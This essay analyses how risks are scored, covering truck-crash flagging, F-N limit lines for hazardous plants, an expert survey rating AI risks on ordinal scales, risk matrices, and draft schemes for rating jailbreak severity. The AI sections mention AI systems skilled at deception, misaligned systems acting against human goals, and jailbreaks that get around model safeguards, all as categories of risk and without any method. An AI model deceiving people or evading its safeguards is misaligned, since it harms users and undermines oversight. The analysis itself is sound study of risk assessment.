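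Fatal crashes make up about 3% of the crashes in FMCSA's records, or 1 for every 32 others, which is close to the ratio at the top of Heinrich's triangle. The ratio itself proves little, because there would be some such ratio wherever severe accidents are rarer than minor ones, whether or not the two have anything else in common.

Critics of the triangle argue that fatal accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Many minor injuries at work are cuts and strains, while deaths come from falls, explosions and heavy machinery. Better gloves will reduce cut hands but not the risk of an explosion. The police reports from 2015 suggest a similar limit in trucking. If carriers cause 36% of the fatal crashes they are involved in, a carrier that halves the number it causes will reduce its total fatal crashes by 18%. Even a perfect measure of a carrier's brake maintenance and driver training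 would not explain most of its fatal crashes.

FMCSA's 2022 comparison is a large test of the weaker claim that minor violations predict crashes in general. The existing method flagged 50,002 carriers using data from September 2016 to September 2018, and the agency then counted their crashes over the next two years.

| Reason for flagging | Carriers flagged | Later crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
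| Unsafe driving | 12,786 | 10.32 |
| Past crashes | 8,822 | 9.77 |
| Working hours | 23,493 | 8.54 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 18,764 | 8.06 |
| Hazardous materials | 490 | 6.55 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 805 | 5.51 |
| Driver fitness | 2,313 | 3.75 |
| Any of these | 50,002 | 7.08 |
| National average | | 5.00 |

Some minor violations clearly help predict crashes. Carriers flagged for speeding, phone use and other unsafe driving went on to crash slightly more than those flagged for past crashes. But carriers flagged for driver fitness, which covers things like licences and medical certificates, crashed less than average. The low figure for drugs and alcohol is harder to interpret, because inspectors found such violations in only 0.1% of driver inspections. With so little data behind the score, the figure doesn't show that drunk driving is nearly harmless.

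The results in the middle of the table are less impressive than they look. Carriers that mainly run tractor-trailers and coaches, which cover long distances, average 8.31 crashes per 100 vehicles, against 2.53 for other carriers. The existing method does not separate these two kinds of carrier when it scores working hours or maintenance. A random list of long-haul carriers would have a crash rate close to those of the carriers flagged in these two categories. When FMCSA tried separating the two kinds in these categories, the flagged carriers' crash rate fell, as one would expect if part of the apparent success came from picking out long-haul fleets. FMCSA then dropped the idea. The result for unsafe driving is more convincing because the method already separates the two kinds of carrier in that category and adjusts the score for mileage.

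None of this tests whether the categories predict fatal crashes in particular. Fatal crashes are 3% of the total, or about 0.15 per 100 vehicles over two years, so even doubling them would barely change a category's overall rate of 8 or 10. The records are probably large enough to test this, though. Carriers flagged for unsafe driving had 27,255 crashes in the following two years, of which about 800 would be fatal at the usual 3%. FMCSA could compare these carriers' fatal crashes per mile with those of similar carriers it didn't flag, and do the same for each of the other categories.

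## Industrial accidents: giving large accidents extra weight

Truck crashes are common enough for FMCSA to check a score against later crashes. The owner of a chlorine tank can't do that, because the tank may stand for decades without a serious leak. Engineers instead estimate how often the tank will fail and model how many neighbours the gas would reach. Regulators also have to decide whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but some regulators give the single large accident more weight when they set limits for hazardous plants.

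### The F-N curve and its limit line

An F-N curve is a risk curve that shows the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, for every number N. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* uses an example with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 a year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The curve's height is 0.011 from N = 1 to N = 10, because both accidents kill at least that many, and 0.001 from N = 11 to N = 100. Adding up the heights at every whole number gives 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2, which is the expected number of deaths a year.

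A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death. The exponent α sets how fast the limit falls as accidents get larger, and is the downward slope of the line on logarithmic axes. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a slope of 1 risk-neutral, since accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which reflects an aversion to large accidents.

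The Dutch limit for a hazardous installation has C = 0.001 and a slope of 2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a single point instead. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) gives that point as an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years, and reports that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extends the point into a line with a slope of 1, which makes C equal to 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01.

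| Deaths, at least | Dutch limit, per year | British line, per year | How many times stricter the Dutch limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The last column overstates the difference in practice, because the two lines have different consequences. A British site just below the line still had to reduce its risks as far as was reasonably practicable, although HSE did not force a site to act on societal risk alone. Dutch authorities have to justify their decision even when a site is within the limit.

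The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) describes European practice as converging on the Dutch figures. That is hard to reconcile with the British line or with *Societal risk criteria*, a comparison by the consultancy Risktec in which regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100. Risktec questions the merits of the Dutch limit because it is so restrictive.

### Two plants that each expect 0.1 deaths a year

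The slope's counterpart in a score is the exponent a in power weighting, applied here to the number of deaths in each accident:

score = f₁ × N₁^a + f₂ × N₂^a + …

For a plant with only one possible accident, the exponent a in the score has the same effect as the slope α of the limit line. The accident is on the line when f × N^α = C, so if a equals α, all accidents on the line have the same score.

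Suppose a gas-bottling plant averages 0.1 accidents a year, each of which kills one neighbour, and a chlorine depot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year at both sites.

| Exponent | Bottling plant | Chlorine depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 |

The bottling plant's score is the same at every exponent, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Each death at the depot gets a weight of N^(a − 1), which is about 16 at an exponent of 1.4 and 1,000 at an exponent of 2. A regulator who took the exponent of 2 literally would spend as much to prevent one expected death at the depot as to prevent 1,000 at bottling plants.

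The limit lines give the same comparison. Both plants exceed the British limit by a factor of 10. The bottling plant exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of 100, and the depot exceeds it by a factor of 100,000.

A large exponent also makes the score more sensitive to errors in the estimated death toll. If the engineers' estimate for the depot is twice the true toll, its score doubles at an exponent of 1 and quadruples at 2. Such errors are likely. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that risk estimates for industrial sites varied by orders of magnitude with the model and the engineer's judgement. The Dutch government eventually required everyone to use the same model, which makes sites comparable but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

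### Where 1.5, 1.4 and 2 came from

The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed an early version of the idea in 1967, when he was looking for a way to choose sites for nuclear power stations. He plotted the size of a radioactive release against its probability and drew lines through accidents that he considered equally serious. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, explains that Farmer first drew a line with a slope of 1 and then suggested a steeper one for actual use. Momal expresses Farmer's steeper lines as

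value of risk = p^(1 − r) × x

where p is the probability, x the size of the loss and r the degree of aversion, about 0.33 for Farmer. Two accidents with the same value on this formula also have the same p × x^(1/(1 − r)). Farmer's lines therefore correspond to a severity exponent of about 1.5.

Single accidents that are equally serious under one formula are equally serious under the other, but the formulas differ when scores are added together. If an analyst lists one leak with a probability of 1 in 10,000 as ten separate leaks of 1 in 100,000 each, the total of Momal's values rises by a factor of about 2.1, even though the plant is unchanged. The total power-weighted score stays the same. It is therefore safer to put the exponent on the severity when adding up many scenarios.

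HSE used a power-weighted score called a risk integral to screen sites. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) describes a quick version that needs only the death toll and frequency of the worst accident, and fills in the rest of the curve by assuming a slope of 1. HSE's guidance implies an exponent of about 1.4. It places the boundary of uncomfortably high risk at a risk integral of about 500,000 or an expected 75,000 deaths, both per million years. A site whose curve follows the British line up to 1,000 deaths would have an expected 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075 deaths a year, or 75,000 per million years. For that site, an exponent of 1.4 gives a risk integral of about 520,000, while 1.3 gives about 300,000 and 1.5 about 920,000.

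The choice between HSE's two measures changes the result for the bottling plant. The plant and the depot each have an expected toll of 100,000 deaths per million years, which is over the boundary of 75,000. On the risk integral, the depot scores about 1.6 million, well over the boundary of 500,000, but the bottling plant scores only 100,000 and is under it.

The risk integral also depends more than expected deaths do on the large-accident end of the curve, which engineers know least about. For a site on the British line, accidents with 1,000 deaths contribute 13% of the expected deaths and 30% of the risk integral. Fowler and colleagues found that the quick method tended to overestimate the frequency of the worst accident, and by more when the death toll was larger. HSE later told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had cast doubt on using formulas that give large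 accidents extra weight.

The Dutch exponent has a more formal justification, though perhaps one that came afterwards. Jonkman and colleagues write that the government first developed the limit for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major-hazard sites. TU Delft attributes the steep slope to public aversion to large death tolls and also derives it from a score proposed by the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences:

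score = expected deaths a year + k × standard deviation of deaths a year

The committee proposed k = 3. If an installation has at most one accident a year, and that accident has a small yearly probability p and kills N people, the standard deviation of its yearly deaths is close to N × √p. On that assumption, the bottling plant scores about 1.0 and the depot about 30.

For M similar and independent installations, the standard deviation is about N × √(M × p). When accidents are rare and large, this term is much bigger than the expected deaths, so a national limit S on the score becomes

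3 × N × √(M × p) ≤ S, or p ≤ (S ÷ 3)² ÷ (M × N²)

The N² in the last expression gives the Dutch slope of 2. With 1,000 installations and S = 3 deaths a year, the limit is 0.001 ÷ N², the same as the Dutch limit.

The committee's method sets S at 100 deaths a year multiplied by a "policy factor" for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. TU Delft has to use a factor of 0.03 to get the Dutch limit. Its own table suggests 0.01 for people who live near a factory and don't benefit from it, which would make the limit nine times stricter. The derivation explains why someone who cares about the standard deviation would choose a slope of 2, but it doesn't independently support the height of the line.

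### Asking nuclear safety professionals

Momal tried to find out whether his colleagues at IRSN, France's institute for nuclear safety, shared Farmer's aversion. He asked them how far an accident's probability would have to fall for its risk to fall by a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 10. He left "risk" undefined because he wanted to know how people felt about it. To halve the risk, someone who cares only about expected loss would halve the probability, while someone with Farmer's aversion would divide it by about 2.8.

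Respondents gave separate answers for a severe accident, with controlled releases of radioactivity, and a major one, with releases comparable to Fukushima's. Momal first interviewed four colleagues who knew the institute's estimates of accident costs. Their average r was 0.35 for the severe accident and 0.41 for the major one, equivalent to severity exponents of about 1.5 and 1.7. Individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

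He then handed out questionnaires at two talks on accident costs and got 37 back. People had five to ten minutes to answer and found the questions very hard. Many treated them as a school test and used a simple formula, such as copying the factor in the question or squaring it. Eleven of the 37 copied the factor for both accidents, which implies no aversion. Another eight did so only for the severe accident. The remaining answers averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.45 for the severe accident, and those that showed any aversion to the major accident averaged over 0.6.

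Momal concludes that the survey tends to support Farmer, but this depends a lot on how one treats the people who copied the factor. If they meant what they wrote, his breakdown of the answers implies averages of about 0.23 for the severe accident and 0.44 for the major one, or exponents of about 1.3 and 1.8. If they were only guessing at the right answer, the other respondents' formulas are suspect too. The clearest result is that many people gave a higher r for the larger accident, which a single fixed exponent can't represent. The survey covered few people at only one employer, so it is weak evidence for any particular number. Momal recommends interviews over questionnaires for future work.

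### Evans and Verlander's objection to limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023) restate the argument in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. To judge a plant by a limit line, one divides its F-N curve by the limit at every N. The plant is tolerable if the largest ratio is at most 1. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the verdict, however much risk it contains.

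Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows that two plants can be equally acceptable under the same line even though one is expected to cause 7.5 times as many deaths. On a line with C = 0.01 and a slope of 1, a plant with a single possible accident can just touch the limit with an expected 0.01 deaths a year. A plant that touches the limit at every number of deaths up to 1,000 has an expected 0.075 deaths a year.

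The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Verlander require that if two systems are each just tolerable separately, the pair should be just tolerable under the systems' combined limit. Suppose the limit for each is 1 ÷ N. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both are exactly at the limit.

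Together, the two systems have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths. The combined limit at 10 deaths is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the ratio there is 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5. The pair therefore has a wide margin, although neither system had any on its own. This result depends on where the site's boundary is drawn. If the regulator treats the pair as one site and keeps the limit at 1 ÷ N, the frequency of 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1 and the site fails.

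Evans and Verlander propose instead minimising expected disutility, or average harm, which adds up across systems. If two systems each reach their limit, their combined expected disutility equals the sum of the two limits. The power-weighted score is an expected disutility in which an accident with N deaths has a disutility of N^a, so a regulator can keep an aversion to large accidents and still have scores that add up across systems.

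The flood committee's scores for independent sites can't be added to get their combined score, because standard deviations don't add that way. Two independent chlorine depots each score about 30.1, but together they score about 42.6 instead of 60.2.

Power weighting also has a boundary problem, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a developer wants to build homes for 1,000 people beside the depot, and the leak would kill them all. With an exponent of 1.4, the estate adds 1.6 to the score. If the developer instead submits ten plans for 100 people each, and the planners assess each one as if nobody else lived there, the plans add a total of 0.63. With an exponent of 1, both methods give 0.1. Planners can avoid the problem by always calculating the score for everyone the leak would reach.

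Defenders of limit lines mostly point to how regulators use them. O'Donnell's table of risk measures mentions the criticism, cites a 1998 reply by I. L. Hirst and still lists "no significant disadvantages" for F-N curves. He expects the lines to guide an initial view of a site, and he values the curve for showing whether common small accidents or rare large ones account for most of the expected deaths. This is a good defence of drawing the curve and of using a line to pick sites for closer study. It doesn't justify using the line to make the final decision, which is the use Evans and Verlander's objection applies to most strongly.

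*Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied* (Schaerlaekens, 2025), a paper from the Flemish government, gives a more fundamental reply by rejecting expected disutility as the standard. It follows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who puts three rules in strict order: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, avoid catastrophes, and minimise expected deaths. Flanders accordingly adds a cap on severity to its F-N limit. A plant fails if a realistic accident there could cause more than 1,000 casualties, however low the probability of that accident.

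Critics of the gate complain that a company gets no credit for measures that make the accident less likely but not smaller. Schaerlaekens accepts that analysts then have to decide which accidents are too unrealistic to include. That decision reintroduces probability as a cutoff, so an accident just likely enough to be considered realistic can close a plant, while a slightly less likely one is ignored.

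### Counting every death equally

The Netherlands doesn't apply its exponent of 2 consistently. Jongejan (2008) points out in *How safe is safe enough?* that the country's industrial limits give extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences value each death equally, however many people die in the flood.

Giving large accidents extra weight can change which areas get priority. Jonkman and colleagues ranked areas of the Netherlands enclosed by flood defences by the height of the lowest limit line that each area would satisfy. With a line of slope 2, Zuid-Holland ranked second and scored 103, against 39 for the island of Dordrecht. But a flood is five times as likely in Dordrecht, where expected deaths are about 0.20 a year, against 0.16 in Zuid-Holland. Among the eight areas with the highest scores, Zuid-Holland drops to seventh when ranked by expected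 deaths.

The moral case for equal weights is that a death is no worse for the victim because others die at the same time. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, illustrates this with 1,000 people who either each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying or share a 1 in 1,000 chance of all dying together. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, so people who care only about surviving would pay the same to remove either risk. A government that spends more on the shared risk will save fewer lives with the same money.

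Linnerooth-Buyer doubts that people care only about their own odds of dying. She distinguishes an aversion to large death tolls from an aversion to collective risks over which people have little control. The second seems easier to defend, since it doesn't imply that a life is worth more when others die too. But an exponent on N, the number of deaths, is a poor way to express it, because N is weak evidence of whether the victims had any control.

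Surveys and experiments provide limited evidence of a general aversion to large death tolls. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of how people judge risks of large losses of life and found more evidence against the aversion than for it. A literature review that O'Donnell cites reached a similar conclusion, but it found that people react more strongly to accidents they dread, accidents they can blame on a company or government, and accidents that suggest more danger to come. A sign of further danger is a reason to investigate an accident closely, but it doesn't imply that the accident's victims matter more.

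Large accidents can still do more than proportional damage in other ways. Jongejan notes that when people can't buy full insurance at a fair price, bearing a risk costs them more than the expected loss. The Dutch flood analyses implicitly assume that people can buy such insurance, an assumption he considers wrong for large floods.

Høj recommends estimating such indirect consequences directly instead of relying on the slope of a line. He values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates that, for an accident with 1,000 deaths, a slope of 2 implies nearly 7 trillion francs of harm beyond the deaths themselves. A slope of 3 implies about 7,000 trillion, over 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. By the same method, the British exponent of 1.4 implies about 104 billion francs. That figure is conceivable, and a regulator could compare it with the costs of evacuation, lost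 production and cleanup in past disasters before adopting the exponent.

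## AI risks scored on rating scales: an expert survey and a jailbreak scale

Regulators of chemical plants could debate which exponent to use because they measured harm in deaths. Many harms from AI have no common unit. There is no agreed way to convert a million leaked medical records or a rigged election into deaths, so people who compare AI risks usually sort harms into levels, for instance from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but no defined distances between them. Expected loss depends on those distances, so anyone who averages or multiplies the levels assumes particular distances, often without noticing.

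### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might cause between 2025 and 2030. The risks include toxic content, discrimination, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw the spread of the group's ratings and the reasons people had given, and could change their own ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

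For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. The main scenario, "business as usual", assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards aimed at AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The rubric defined each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

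| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
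| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A rating of "catastrophic" could therefore mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

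On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, the average was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Even in a second scenario, in which companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the average was still at least 5% for every risk.

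There are several reasons not to read these alarming numbers as forecasts. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated the risks they worked on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35%, though one of them set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. In Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, co-author Peter Slattery says the results show what experts consider worth paying attention to now, and that the team isn't claiming these things will definitely happen.

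The 18 probabilities also can't be combined into a chance that something catastrophic happens, because the survey didn't ask for the joint probability and many of the risks overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Slattery calls competition between developers "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so much of its harm already appears elsewhere on the list. An expected loss summed over all 24 risks would count such harms more than once.

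### What counts as one harm

In an expected loss, severity is the harm from a single occurrence. The survey instead asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, and experts could read that as the harm from the worst single event or the total harm from many small ones.

At least one expert, writing about discrimination, added up many small harms. The expert expected biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year, and doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. Over five years, $20 billion a year comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the rubric, although a single rejected job application would rate no higher than the lowest levels. An expert who thought only of single events would rate the same risk much lower. The severity levels can therefore already include frequency, and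 two experts who agree on all the facts could give very different ratings.

In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The areas of harm are also hard to compare. A data breach affecting 2 million people and an accident that kills 500,000 are both rated "severe". The researchers suspect that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, although it is on the same level as 1 million. Because the highest applicable level counts, a risk can reach level 4 through the area with the lowest threshold.

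Another expert asked what the harm was being compared with. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the formula may still leave them better off. Rating the harm therefore requires choosing a zero point, as in the example of the patient deciding between medication and surgery, and each expert chose one privately.

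### Two summaries of the same answers

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart reduces each risk's five probabilities to two numbers. The first is the expected severity, which is the sum of each severity level's number times its probability. The second is the probability of substantial harm or worse, which is the total probability of levels 3, 4 and 5.

The group's own example is a risk with probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5%, from negligible to catastrophic. Its expected severity is

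0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

and its probability of substantial harm or worse is 50%. Call it risk C, and compare it with a made-up risk D, which is more likely to do substantial harm but can't do anything worse. The last column gives the levels values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

| Risk | Probabilities of levels 1 to 5 | Expected severity, 1 to 5 | Substantial or worse | Expected severity, tenfold steps |
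|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20, 30, 30, 15, 5% | 2.55 | 50% | 683 |
| D | 10, 30, 60, 0, 0% | 2.50 | 60% | 63 |

C ranks slightly higher on expected severity, but D ranks higher on the probability of substantial harm. The second measure counts a catastrophe the same as an accident with one casualty, so C's entire upper tail adds only 20 percentage points.

The paper's table of the five most severe real risks lists the expected severity and the chance of catastrophe for each, and the ranking depends on which measure is used. These two figures don't determine the probability of substantial harm or worse. For dangerous capabilities, for example, they are consistent with any probability from about 64% to 100%.

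| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

Competitive dynamics ranks above power centralization on expected severity but below it on the chance of catastrophe. The difference is small and may mean nothing, since the two risks had different raters (68 people claimed expertise in the first and 80 in the second). The two measures differ more clearly on false information, which ranks fifth on expected severity but has a lower chance of catastrophe than two risks outside the top five. These are AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals (about 17%), and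 governance failure (about 14%). A government would therefore address false information before those two if it ranked risks by expected severity, and after them if it cared mainly about catastrophes.

The ranking also depends on who is asked. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but the specialists who rated its severity put it twentieth.

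### What the numbers 1 to 5 assume

If severity levels are numbered 1 to 5, moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to minor harm adds 0.01 to the expected severity, and so does moving one point from severe to catastrophic harm. This is absurd as a valuation, because it makes the step from a few bruises to a broken leg as important as the step from 500,000 deaths to several million.

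In MIT FutureTech's example, the 5% chance of catastrophe contributes 0.25 of the 2.55, or about a tenth. With tenfold steps, the calculation becomes

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 683.2

and catastrophe contributes 500, or 73%. The experts' probabilities are the same in both cases.

Even tenfold steps are small compared with those in the rubric's column for financial loss, where the levels from minor to catastrophic begin at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $100 billion. Each level starts at least a hundred times higher than the one before. With hundredfold steps, catastrophe would contribute 97% of the score in the example, and the other four probabilities would hardly affect it.

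The choice of steps also changes how real risks compare. On the 1-to-5 scale, dangerous capabilities scores 1.5% higher than false information, a difference small enough to call a tie. With tenfold steps, dangerous capabilities would score roughly 20 to 75% higher. The range is wide because the published figures don't show how the experts divided the remaining probability among the lower levels. With hundredfold steps, power centralization would overtake competitive dynamics and misalignment would overtake false information, whatever the missing figures are.

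Safeguards also look less useful on the 1-to-5 scale than when measured by the chance of catastrophe. In the scenario with pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophe falls from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. The expected severity of the 24 risks falls by only 0.36 to 0.53 points. For dangerous capabilities, expected severity falls by 10 to 15%, while the chance of catastrophe falls by 44%.

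The flatter scale gives more stable scores. The experts agreed fairly well that typical harm would be around "substantial" but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophes. A score with tenfold steps depends mostly on that probability, much as a crash score with a weight of 949 depends mostly on whether someone happened to die. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, so even a large gap between their scores would be uncertain. But the flat scale is stable because it gives almost no weight to the outcomes that people most want to prevent. It would be better to use realistic steps and show the uncertainty.

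This is possible because the researchers asked experts for full probability distributions and published the data, so anyone can apply other values to the levels. MIT's *Delphi findings* page already ranks the risks by their chance of catastrophe by default, and readers can switch to the 1-to-5 average. The survey's scores would be much harder to correct if each expert had given only one number for severity and one for likelihood.

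### Multiplying two ratings

Many organisations collect those two numbers and use a risk matrix, a grid with frequency levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Each cell has a colour or a priority. Organisations often fill in the grid by multiplying the two level numbers, so a harm rated 2 for frequency and 3 for severity scores 6.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) notes that risk matrices are popular in fields from terrorism to highway construction, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions. Cox found that they can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

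For example, suppose the operator of the assistant with a million conversations a month rates frequency from 1 to 5 for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases a month, and severity from 1 to 5 for harms of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Suppose also that, in addition to its two earlier harms, the assistant quotes customers the wrong refund.

| Harm | Cases a month | Severity | Expected loss | Ratings | Product | Sum |
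|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 5 and 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Severe failure | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong refund | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 |

The wrong refunds get the highest product, although they cause a tenth as much harm as either of the others. Multiplying ratings favours harms in the middle of both scales and undervalues frequent minor harms and rare severe ones, which a combined score is supposed to flag.

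Adding the ratings corrects the mistake here and puts the three harms in the right order. Each step up either scale stands for a factor of ten, so the ratings are logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. The method works exactly only because every harm in the table is at the bottom of its level. If one level covers 10 to 100 cases and another covers severities from 100 to 1,000, two harms with identical ratings can differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. Adding also fails if the steps on the two scales stand for different factors, or if nobody has said what they stand for.

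Cox warns that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its users could do better by choosing at random, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. This is probably true of most lists of AI harms, where the worst harms are also the rarest.

*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains to project managers another result Cox proved, which directly affects rare catastrophes. Suppose a matrix has a green cell for the lowest frequency and severity, and every risk in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green one. Then no cell in the lowest frequency band can be red. That band usually includes every frequency down to zero, so even at the highest severity it contains some risks with a smaller expected loss than some risks in the green cell.

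A matrix that is faithful to expected loss in this sense can therefore never mark a harm in its lowest frequency band as red, however severe the harm. An organisation that colours that corner red anyway has added a severity gate, which may be sensible but should be deliberate. It could instead add more low-frequency bands, so that a harm expected once in a hundred years doesn't share a band with one expected once in a million years.

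Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices on practical grounds. He accepts that they can produce misleading ratings in inexperienced or biased hands, but he values them for keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to critics, he says he mostly agrees with their findings but thinks they study the matrix in isolation from the information that people bring to it. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how patients use the drug.

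This defence is a fair description of a good workshop. If the product of two ratings ranks wrong refunds above a severe failure, someone will probably object, and the group will change the ratings or ignore them. The defence doesn't apply to scores that a computer calculates and compares with a threshold, because nobody is there to object. It is also no reason to start from a product when a sum, or the estimated numbers themselves, would take no longer to work out.

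### Rating a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets around an AI model's safeguards by prompting it in an unusual way. Developers receive reports of many jailbreaks and have to decide which to deal with first. In June 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it was developing with its partners in Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares rating jailbreaks with rating flaws in ordinary software, where the industry has two decades of experience with three different tools. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree that ends in an action, such as repairing the flaw at once or waiting for the next scheduled update. A security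 team has to combine CVSS and EPSS to get something like an expected loss. If it sorts its work by CVSS alone, it may spend its time on severe flaws that nobody is exploiting.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that scores four components from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. One component, capability gain, is how much the jailbreak lets someone do that they otherwise couldn't. It also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating.

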